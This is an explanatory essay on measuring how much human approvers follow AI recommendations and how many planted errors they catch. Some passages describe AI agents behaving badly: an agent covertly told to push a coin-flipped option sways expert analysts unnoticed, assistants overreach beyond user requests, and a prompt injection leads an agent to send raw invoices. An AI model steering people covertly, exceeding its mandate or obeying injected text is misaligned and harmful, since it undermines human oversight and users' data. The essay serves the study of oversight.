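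Earlier contact with the AI may still influence an approver's unaided choice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's answer. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases. During the study, the researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice, so they added case order to their analysis to track this.

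An approver who has seen a thousand recommendations has had far more practice than those participants. If the office's AI nearly always prefers the plan with the middle price, she may choose that plan on the first screen out of habit. Her unaided choices will then mostly match the recommendations, leaving only a few cases from which to calculate her switch rate. She will look independent when she has only learned to predict the AI. Approvers who know that someone is counting their switches may do this deliberately. To check for this, the assessor could give the same menus to engineers who have never worked with the system. If the approvers match its recommendations much more often than those engineers do, and the engineers' choices are just as good, then familiarity with the AI is a likely reason.

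### People change their minds without advice

In the two-step design, every move to the recommended plan counts as a response to the recommendation, even though people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated research ideas on a ten-point scale in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. One human-written idea appeared unchanged in both sessions, and nobody told the participants it would. Its average score rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01).

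That average hides most of the movement, because some researchers' scores rose and others fell. From the published figures, the changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a single researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that her opinion had really changed. The researchers' scores shifted considerably even though nobody had advised them about that idea between the two ratings.

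An approver who chooses twice within ten minutes will remember her first answer, so she should drift less than someone who returns after three weeks. She is also picking one of three plans, which is a coarser judgment than a score out of ten. The office therefore can't use the Duke figures to work out how much of its switching is drift. It has to measure drift itself by running some cases in which the approver chooses, sees a second screen with no recommendation, and chooses again.

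Suppose the office does this with another 200 cases. The first choice again differs from the hidden recommendation in 80 of them. On the second look, the approvers switch to the recommended plan in 8 of those 80 without knowing which plan it is, a baseline rate of 10%. About 8 of the 64 switches in the original sample would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the recommendation accounts for the other 56, or 70% of the disagreements.

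Drift towards the recommended plan is probably more common than drift away from it. Some approvers make a mistake in their first choice, such as misreading a cost or overlooking a deadline, and correct it on a second look. Since the AI mostly recommends sound plans, the corrected choice will often match the recommendation. Without a baseline, the assessor would count an approver who caught her own mistake as one who gave in to the AI. Comparing choices made with the recommendation shown and with it hidden avoids this problem, because each approver chooses only once.

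### What published studies measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Twenty used a design with more than one step. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight agreement and eight switching. Only one used the weight of advice.

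These counts probably make the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, which left the more careful work. Their appendix also misprints the formula for weight of advice, which is inverted, and the one for relative self-reliance, which has the same sum in the numerator and denominator and so always equals 1. None of the appendix's reliance formulas subtracts the switching that would occur without advice.

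Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at one-off encounters with a system, although someone who approves plans for a living can grow more trusting or more wary over years. Raees and Papangelis also found little work on tasks without a fixed right answer, or on people who can alter what the AI proposes. Approvers routinely face such tasks and alter proposals. Someone who first prefers the patch, then accepts plan B but moves the work from summer to spring, is hard to place in any of the tables above. Under the rule for edits used with the approval records, a change of timing counts as a refusal, so she would not be counted as switching, even though the AI's recommendation may have led her to give up the patch.

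The first step is hard to locate when a person converses with a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the model can argue for several options, decline to recommend any, or influence how the person frames the problem over many exchanges. A user may also accept the argument for a recommendation and still reject the recommendation. They suggest tracking a person's position across exchanges and measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version. For an office whose approvers can question the AI about its plans, the simplest precaution is to record the unaided choice before the conversation starts, because an approver who has spent twenty minutes asking about the school roof may know which plan the AI recommends without having seen the mark.

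## Assigning the recommendation at random

Asking approvers to choose before seeing the AI's recommendation can alter the decisions an assessor wants to observe, because people may defend an answer they have already recorded. Assigning the recommendation at random avoids this problem. The approver still sees three plans and one recommendation, as usual, but the recommended plan is chosen at random.

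In ordinary work, an approver may pick the plan marked as the AI's recommendation because of the mark, or because she likes the plan for the same reasons as the AI. Assigning the mark at random separates these explanations, because over many cases the marked plans are on average no better, cheaper or quicker than the unmarked ones. If approvers still choose the marked plans more often than chance would produce, the cause must be the mark or something that accompanies it, such as the AI's argument or a place at the top of the screen.

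Approvers who ignore the AI choose the marked plan at the same rate whatever their own preferences. Suppose everyone in the example office ignores the AI and prefers the middle-priced plan on every menu. The draw marks that plan a third of the time, so they choose the marked plan in a third of cases, as would an approver who chose by throwing a die.

### Working out the follow share

The follow share is the share of choices that go wherever the recommendation points. Let K be the number of plans on the menu, P the share of choices that land on the marked plan, and F the follow share. Choices that follow the mark always land on it. The remaining choices land on it only when the draw happens to mark the plan the approver would have picked anyway, which is 1/K of the time. So

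P = F + (1 − F)/K

and solving for F gives

follow share = (P − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Suppose the office assigns the mark at random in 150 cases with three plans each, and its approvers choose the marked plan in 93 of them. P is then 62%, and the follow share is (0.62 − 0.333)/0.667, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 55%. By chance, the mark would fall on the plan the approver already preferred in about 50 cases. In the other 100, approvers switched to the marked plan about 43 times.

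The follow share is a switch rate for a mark that carries no information. Estimating the switch rate earlier meant hiding the recommendation in some cases to find out how often approvers matched it anyway. With a random mark, those cases are unnecessary, because an approver who cannot see the mark will match it 1/K of the time, whatever she prefers. Replacing "agreement when hidden" with 1/K in the earlier formula gives the follow share.

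A second calculation gives the same figure. In the office's test, approvers chose the marked plan 62% of the time and the two unmarked plans 38% of the time, or 19% each. The difference between 62% and 19% is again 43 points. This version is safer if approvers can reject the whole menu. Suppose that in 150 cases they chose the marked plan 93 times, chose an unmarked plan 45 times, and rejected all three plans 12 times. The difference is now 62% − 15%, or 47 points. The first formula would still give 43 because it assumes that approvers who ignore the mark choose the marked plan one time in three, even when some of them reject every plan.

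### Four ways to respond to a recommendation

Both calculations assume that recommending an option never causes anyone to reject it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, describe the responses this assumption rules out. They study a person who chooses between two options, such as whether to hire an applicant, after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. For each case they define three "potential decisions": what the person would do if the algorithm recommended one option, if it recommended the other, and if it recommended nothing. Only one of these decisions happens, but together the three describe how the person responds to the recommendation.

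An approver who chooses between two options in each of three situations can respond in eight ways, which McLaughlin and Spiess sort into four types. These are the types for an approver who would choose to patch a roof without a recommendation:

| Response type | Patch recommended | No recommendation | Replacement recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Patch | Patch | Patch |
| Comply | Patch | Patch | Replacement |
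| Defy | Replacement | Patch | Patch |
| Change | Replacement | Patch | Replacement |

The "change" type looks strange, but it could describe someone who reads the plans properly only when the AI has made a recommendation.

A random mark lets an assessor compare what approvers choose when the AI recommends the patch with what they choose when it recommends the replacement. People who ignore the recommendation and people of the "change" type choose the same plan either way, so neither group affects the comparison. The follow share on a two-plan menu is therefore the share who comply minus the share who defy. McLaughlin and Spiess assume monotonicity, which means that a recommendation can only move people towards the recommended option. This assumption rules out defiance and "change", so under it the follow share equals the share who comply.

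They argue that defiance makes little sense unless the algorithm is badly designed or managers have given people a reason to resist it. A manager can easily give such a reason by complaining that approvers agree with the AI too often, since some may then avoid the marked plan to look independent. When approvers deliberately avoid the mark in a share a of choices, the formula gives F − a/(K − 1) instead of F. If they did so in 10% of the office's choices, the true follow share would be 48% rather than the estimated 43%. A negative result suggests that avoidance outweighs following. On a three-plan menu, the result can fall as low as −50%, when everyone avoids the mark.

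McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that people respond to the whole pattern of recommendations, not just the one in front of them. A manager will read "hire" differently if the algorithm recommends hiring everybody. Likewise, if every recommendation in the office were random, approvers would eventually notice that the advice was worthless and stop following it, and the assessor would learn little about ordinary work. The 150 random cases therefore need to be scattered among many more real ones.

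### Why the office's two figures differ

The office's approvers switched to the AI's real recommendation in 80% of disagreements, but their follow share was 43% when the recommendation was marked at random. The confidence intervals, 70% to 87% and 31% to 55%, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Part of the gap between 80% and 43% comes from how the tests count. About 10 points of the 80% was drift, meaning approvers changed their minds on second thought. Recommending a plan at random removes drift, since a second thought is no more likely to lead to the recommended plan than to any other. Without drift, the gap is between 70% and 43%.

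The menus also differ. The assessor places random marks only on menus where every plan is defensible, but in most of the 80 disagreements the approver had first chosen a flawed plan and the AI recommended a sound one, so approvers were right to switch. In the 12 disagreements where both plans were sound, they switched in 7, or 58%. This figure is the fairer one to compare with the 43%, but with so few cases its confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 80%. The office therefore has no good evidence that its approvers follow real marks more than random ones when the plans are equally good.

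If a larger sample confirmed a gap, it could be good news, because approvers may be responding to the content of the AI's arguments. The AI presumably has better reasons for the plan it ranks first than for one assigned to it at random, and approvers may notice the weaker argument. But they may only notice that something is odd. If an AI has preferred summer replacements for years and suddenly starts praising patches, people will become wary, and the follow share measured then will understate how much the mark influences them in a normal month. The assessor can check whether the share fell as the test went on. Outside engineers can also rate the AI's arguments without knowing which plan it originally preferred. If they find the arguments for randomly marked plans just as good, weak arguments can't explain the gap.

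### A trial with professional analysts

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a test of this kind on professionals in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study from October 2026. They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, an analysis that took about an hour. A fictional farming cooperative had offered its members a subsidised advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board would extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but had never defined productivity.

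Each analyst worked with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, and made four analytical decisions to reach a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each decision, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives the share of analysts who chose the option the agent recommended. The last column applies the follow-share formula to those figures.

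| Decision | One option | The other option | Took the agent's side | Follow share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more | 90% | 80% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% | 64% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members | 81% | 62% |

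Difference-in-differences compares the change in results at farms that joined the service with the change at farms that didn't. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' results directly and corrects for other differences between them. A competent analyst could defend either method, and the same is true of the options in the other three decisions. But each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

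For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. It also had instructions not to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. A fifth coin flip determined which way the agent leaned on the final recommendation.

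On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent recommended 86% of the time. With two options, the follow share is (0.86 − 0.5)/0.5, or 72%. Herdağdelen and colleagues reached the same figure by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent recommended it with how often they chose it when the agent recommended the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83.

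In 38 cases an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. The analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side and 6% of the time when the agent agreed. The estimated effect on switching was 53 percentage points (p < 0.001). The 6% measures drift, or how often analysts switched without the agent opposing them. According to 新智元, one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before involving the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different approach on two of the decisions, and the analyst told the agent to follow its own recommendation.

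The agent's lean had less direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The study estimated the effect at 17 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so this result is suggestive at best. The share of analysts whose recommendation did not fit their own estimate rose by 23 points, but this result is also suggestive at best (p = 0.110).

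By then, though, most of the influence on the recommendation had already occurred. The analyst's estimate depended on the four earlier decisions, and the board's threshold more or less determined the recommendation from that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. If an organisation asks a person to approve only the final recommendation, that person could disagree with the AI quite often and still have little control over the outcome.

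KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that Herdağdelen and colleagues filed their analysis plan with a public registry only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration leaves researchers some room to choose an analysis that suits the early results. This matters little for the 72-point effect, because when the recommendation is assigned at random, a simple comparison is enough to find an effect that large. It would matter more for a borderline result such as the 17 points.

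The agent's behaviour is a bigger reason for caution. It was following instructions to advocate one side, whereas an ordinary agent may mention a preference mildly or not at all. The 86% therefore shows what a persistent, honest advocate can do, and the figure may be lower in everyday use. Ordinary agents do have preferences, though. KIberblick reports that in a cross-check without an assigned lean, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, but this doesn't show how hard it would push an analyst towards them.

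The analysts also worked with synthetic data on a single task in a field new to them, and just under a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. However, a study of 50 people could detect only a large difference between groups.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved the agent found serious errors of method or code in 6 of those 11 (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 (6%) done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The 11 chose their own group, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation, and they are too few for a precise error rate. Still, an organisation that took the agent away to make analyses more independent might also get more analyses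 with serious errors.

### What the analysts wrote afterwards

After the task, the analysts filled out a questionnaire on why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Of the analysts, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent had an assigned lean.

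This doesn't mean the experts were hiding something. They were asked for their reasons on the questionnaire, and people who find an argument convincing naturally give it without naming who first made it. A doctor explaining a prescription rarely mentions the lecturer who taught her about the drug. The 新智元 headline describing the experts' decisions as "controlled" by AI goes well beyond the evidence.

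But the answers are a poor guide to what influenced the decision. Research on how people explain their own choices has also examined this problem. A manager would find competent reasons in the analyst's own voice, but would have found equally competent reasons for the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Confidence was no more informative. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake a professional reputation on it), analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73.

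### Sensible trust or a lost check

One can argue that the analysts did nothing wrong. Both options were defensible every time, so following the agent never led them into an error. The agent was honest and competent in the methods, and it gave reasons. An analyst with no firm view loses little by accepting a good argument and saving her time for decisions that have a right answer. McLaughlin and Spiess found some support for this kind of selective deference in an online experiment with 25 hiring decisions per person. Their best-performing algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. People who used it outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

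On this view, a follow share of 72% is no evidence that the same analysts would accept a bad method. Someone who lets a colleague choose between two good restaurants may still refuse to eat at a filthy one. An assessor has to plant flawed plans to find out whether approvers stop them.

This defence is weak because the options were defensible but not interchangeable. Yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost are different goals, and the cooperative needed somebody to work out which one fitted its purpose. Instead, a coin toss largely decided whether the service appeared to clear the threshold. The analysts also heard only one side. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its view first on 77% of decisions, and that on 39% the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".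 An analyst may have weighed that case carefully, but she would probably have accepted the opposite case just as readily.

An agent that makes the same five choices in 91% of runs would push every analyst in the same direction, whereas coin flips would push some each way. IT之家 reports the researchers' concern that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. Ten analyses that agree would look like ten pieces of evidence when they were closer to one. A vendor with an interest in the result could also steer customers without saying anything false, by choosing which defensible option its product recommends.

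Which reading is right depends on why the example office employs approvers. If they are there to catch unsafe repairs, a follow share of 43% among safe plans is no great worry, and even a much higher share might be acceptable. But if they are there to decide whether the city should spend its money on a cheap patch now or a lasting roof next year, choosing among defensible plans is their whole job, and the mark determines 43% of the decisions the office thinks they are making.

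### Running the test in an office

Two outside engineers first read each menu without seeing the AI's preference, and the assessor uses the menu only if both would accept all three plans. If they miss a flawed plan and the random draw marks it as the recommendation, the office has accidentally planted an error without the safeguards that a deliberate one needs. Screening also limits what the result covers, because an approver who follows the mark among three acceptable plans may be much more alert on a menu with a bad one.

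A computer then draws the mark separately for each case, with equal odds for every plan, and stores the result where approvers can't see it. Drawing by week or by person would be simpler, but it would mix the effect of the mark with the effect of a busy week or a trusting approver. The AI should write an argument for each of the three plans before the draw, so that the result can't affect the quality of the argument, and the screen should show only the argument for the marked plan. In half of the cases, chosen by another draw, the screen could show the mark without an argument. If approvers follow the mark as often without an argument as with one, the arguments probably have little effect on their decisions.

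The office's 150 choices come from only three people, but the confidence interval of 31% to 55% is calculated as if the choices were unrelated. If each approver handled 50 cases and they chose the marked plan 50, 23 and 20 times, the total would still be 93, but their individual follow shares would be 100%, 19% and 10%. One approver would always follow the mark and the other two rarely would, so the office's average would not be close to any individual's share.

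With more approvers, the assessor can widen the interval to account for clustering, the similarity among choices made by the same person. A common approximation divides the number of choices by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of choices per person and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one person's choices are. With m = 50 and an r of only 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so 150 choices provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval then runs from about 15% to 71%. Testing 30 approvers five times each would be far more informative than testing three approvers 50 times. An office with only three approvers should report each person's results separately.

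Approvers should know in advance that some recommendations during the year will belong to a test, though not which ones. The warning may make them a little more careful, but discovering a secret test would do lasting damage to their trust in the system. Once every case is complete, the assessor should tell them which marks were random and let them reopen any decision the office has not yet carried out. Telling them earlier would make them doubt the remaining marks. The assessor should also ask whether anyone noticed that marks were random, which helps in interpreting a low follow share.

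### Using chance that is already there

Some offices cannot assign recommendations at random because the law or the vendor's product doesn't allow it. They may still have cases in which the plan marked as recommended was chosen almost by chance.

Suppose the office's AI gives each plan a score out of 100 and marks the highest. When the top two plans score 71.2 and 70.9, the difference is probably noise, and either could have been marked. Over a year, the assessor finds 120 menus on which the top two scores were within a point. Approvers chose the marked plan in 78 of them (65%), the runner-up in 30 (25%) and the third plan in 12 (10%). Since the top two plans should be about equally attractive apart from the mark, the 40-percentage-point difference between their shares estimates the follow share when scores are close, give or take about 15 points.

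When a system labels every plan above a fixed score as recommended, the assessor can compare plans just above the line with plans just below it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Nobody has to mislead an approver, and the records may already exist. Albright's study of bail judges used a related natural experiment.

The comparison fails if anything else changes at the cut-off. If the AI breaks near-ties in favour of the cheaper plan, the marked plans will also be cheaper. If approvers can see the scores, they may be responding to those instead of the mark. Staff who know the cut-off can also adjust what they enter, as counsellors in Polish job centres could. Plans just above the cut-off would then include many that staff already wanted. An unusual cluster of scores there is a warning sign. Even without these problems, the result applies only to near-ties, where approvers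 have the least reason to overrule the AI.

Language models are another source of randomness, because the same model can recommend different plans when it runs twice on the same menu. An assessor could rerun the AI on old menus, find those where its recommendation varies, and treat the recommendation the approver saw as one random draw. Some plans will be more likely to be drawn than others, so the calculation has to use how often the AI recommends each one. There may also be few such menus, because an agent as consistent as the one in the Anthropic trial would rarely change its recommendation. The assessor might then have to wait for a software update that shifts the agent's preferences and compare similar menus from before and after.

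## Planting wrong recommendations and counting what is caught

A planted error is a deliberately wrong recommendation that the assessor slips in among the real ones and blocks from taking effect, which needs special precautions in live work. Because the assessor knows which plans are wrong, the share of planted errors that approvers refuse directly estimates their catch rate. Marking sound plans at random cannot provide this estimate, because nothing the approver picks is a mistake.

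Suppose the example office plants 40 flawed plans over a year and its approvers refuse 14. Their catch rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 50%. An approver who refused 6% of plans at random would stop two or three of the 40, so these approvers are noticing some of the flaws. But they probably miss more than half of the flawed plans.

Some of the 14 refusals may have nothing to do with the flaw. An approver may turn down a roof plan because it looks expensive, without noticing that it leaves out the scaffolding. The assessor should ask for a reason at the time of each refusal and separately count the refusals that name the flaw. If ten of the 14 name it, the approvers found a quarter of the flaws and stopped another tenth of the bad plans for other reasons.

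### What counts as wrong

A catch rate means little unless people agree that the planted recommendation was wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions, so they caught about 60%.

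However, 30 of those 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider good service. Only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. If the phone call is excluded, the catch rate rises from 60% to 68%.

People who wrote their own rules did worse than people who saw only the actions that an AI model had referred to them. Before the day began, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions the assistant then asked about. The 44 participants who saw only referred actions approved 46.1%.

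The 66.8% excludes actions that a "never" rule had blocked or an "allow" rule had let through. When those are included, 60% of overreaching actions took effect in the group with rules. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended, but the original participants showed a similar gap. It is unclear why people approved more under their own rules. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements.

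The study also allows a stricter definition of a mistake, which is approving an action that the person had earlier said the assistant should never take. People with an "ask" rule faced such an action in 56 cases and approved it in 24. An assessor can use the same definition in an office by asking approvers which features would make them refuse a plan, then planting plans with those features months later. Approvers can hardly dispute a standard they set themselves, although some will have changed their minds for good reasons.

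Whether a flawed plan leads to a bad result is a separate question. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, and an AI agent that wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with sound ones, and asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

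The plan for the credit card bill was one of the flawed ones, but the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Participants who trusted that plan were counted as wrong, although they were usually right about the outcome. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request and succeeded only 6% of the time without human help. To measure whether approvers prevent harm, an assessor should plant flaws that reliably cause it.

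Some errors exist only in the pattern across several recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people each picked three of five job candidates to interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally well qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time without advice, 90% when a simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. For low-status jobs, the figures in the same three conditions were 41%, 85% and 14%.

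Wilson and colleagues discarded every trial in which someone picked the unsuitable candidate, about 15% of the total, before calculating the percentages, so these results can't be dismissed as the work of people who weren't reading.

Every recommended candidate could do the job, so no individual choice was a mistake. The fault was in the pattern, which nobody can catch by checking one case, however carefully. The example office would have the same difficulty if its AI kept recommending cheap patches for schools in poor districts and new roofs elsewhere, because each plan might be defensible on its own. To test whether approvers notice the pattern, the assessor would have to show them a month of recommendations together.

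Ibrahim and colleagues describe a further difficulty with language models, whose answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A repair plan may have the right diagnosis and a reasonable schedule but specify a beam that is too weak for the load. The assessor should therefore make one change to a sound plan and have two outside engineers confirm that the change makes it unacceptable. If the plan has other weaknesses, the assessor won't know which one the approver reacted to.

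### How visible the flaw is

Approvers can't catch an error that the screen doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

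The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the approval screen showed.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests caught | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
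| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Similar groups of reviewers caught 45% of the unsafe requests with one screen and 76% of the same requests with another. Two thirds of those requests could be recognised as unsafe only from earlier steps, so even an attentive reviewer who saw just the short description would have had to guess. A low catch rate on a bare approval screen may therefore be the fault of the screen's designer rather than the approver.

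Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 8 further points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The volunteers were unpaid and the analysis wasn't preregistered, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction.

A flaw can also be visible but hard to recognise. In one of the tasks that He and colleagues used, the customer wanted two currency exchanges, and the plan put both in a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it would skip one of the exchanges. A tutorial had explained this rule, but in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% of participants distrusted it, and the agent failed every time. The plan looked like a sensible answer to the request, and participants had to remember the rule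 to see the problem.

Across the three flawed plans, about 13% of the people in those two groups said they didn't trust the plan, and about the same share distrusted the sound plans. Their distrust was therefore almost useless for telling flawed plans from sound ones. However, the flawed and sound plans were for different tasks, which may have affected people's trust.

Other participants could edit the plans, and 104 of 121 changed at least one. Their edits improved the currency plan slightly but, on average, worsened all three plans that were already sound. In a log of edits, these participants would have looked like diligent reviewers.

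The example office can test how hard the flaws are to see before planting them. Suppose the assessor gives the 40 flawed plans to engineers who have plenty of time and know only that some plans may be wrong, and they find 36 of the flaws, or 90%. The office's approvers catch 35%, which is about 39% as many as the engineers. If the engineers had found only 16, or 40%, the approvers' catch rate would be close to the best that could be expected, and the office would need to improve its plans and screens before blaming its approvers.

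It also helps to plant flaws that take different amounts of checking to find. An approver could find a start date in the middle of the exam period by reading the first page. She would have to open the budget to find a missing scaffolding cost, and she would need some engineering knowledge to see that a beam is too weak. If approvers catch most of the bad dates and none of the missing costs, they are probably reading only the first page.

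### One error per person or many

The trial that Anthropic published in August 2026 gave each tester one planted error. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused commands as they came up. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

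The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). Anthropic's customers refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts, so the testers probably noticed the danger some of the time. The comparison is rough because the testers were a different group of people, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

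With so many testers, the average catch rate is precise, but each tester saw only one error, so we can't tell how the catches are distributed. Perhaps every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing, or perhaps 13.6% of them always notice such commands and the rest never do. In the first case, a tester would have a 77% chance of stopping at least one of ten dangerous commands. In the second, most testers would approve all ten. If some people always notice, an employer could select them, but if everyone notices only occasionally, the employer would have to change the work itself.

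The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but so could differences between testers. Those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been less careful from the start.

As with its approval figures, Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low number, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects and a deleted test database wouldn't have harmed them. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but much weaker evidence of how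 often developers do so with their own company's data.

The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. An organisation that keeps human approvers behind an automated filter should therefore plant errors that the filter misses, because those are the only errors its approvers will see.

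Planting many errors per person shows how individuals differ and whether they notice that something has gone wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers set the advice to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

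The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also their catch rate. A physician who tossed a coin would have caught 50%. The catch rate in the Anthropic trial was much lower, at 13.6%, but someone who approved every command there would have caught none. An assessor needs to know what a careless approver would score on the same test before calling any catch rate high or low.

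In the three later blocks, the physicians were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians working without it. They rejected some of the bad advice, but not enough to make up for the harm it did. Half of all the advice they received was wrong, but only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had got worse.

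Half of the physicians had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. In the last block, they caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 physicians in each group, the difference could plausibly range from 27 points in favour of seeing the advice first to about 2 points in favour of deciding first. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that deciding first helps physicians catch errors, but it doesn't show that it makes them worse at it either.

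In the group that decided first, physicians became less confident in their unaided diagnoses over the session, although those diagnoses stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have doubted themselves when the AI disagreed, because they had read that it was 96% accurate. If that is right, repeated AI errors can make an approver easier to mislead.

The trial was artificial in several ways. The physicians heard isolated recordings, with no patient to examine, and the system's reliability always fell in the same order. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that the system had failed. The mismatch makes it hard to separate the effect of wrong advice from that of a confusing display.

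Planting many errors also changes what approvers expect. If one recommendation in 20 is normally flawed and an assessor raises that to one in three, the test no longer reflects the approvers' usual work. In the example office, the 40 planted errors make up about 3% of the 1,200 decisions, on top of the roughly 5% of recommendations that are already flawed. Spreading them over a year keeps the work close to normal. The results are less precise, though, because each of three approvers would see only about 13 planted errors, which is enough to notice an approver who catches nothing but not to rank the other two.

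### What approvers know about the errors

People look harder for mistakes when they know there are some. The experiments differ in what participants were told. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Wilson and colleagues told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time, and revealed its real purpose only at the end.

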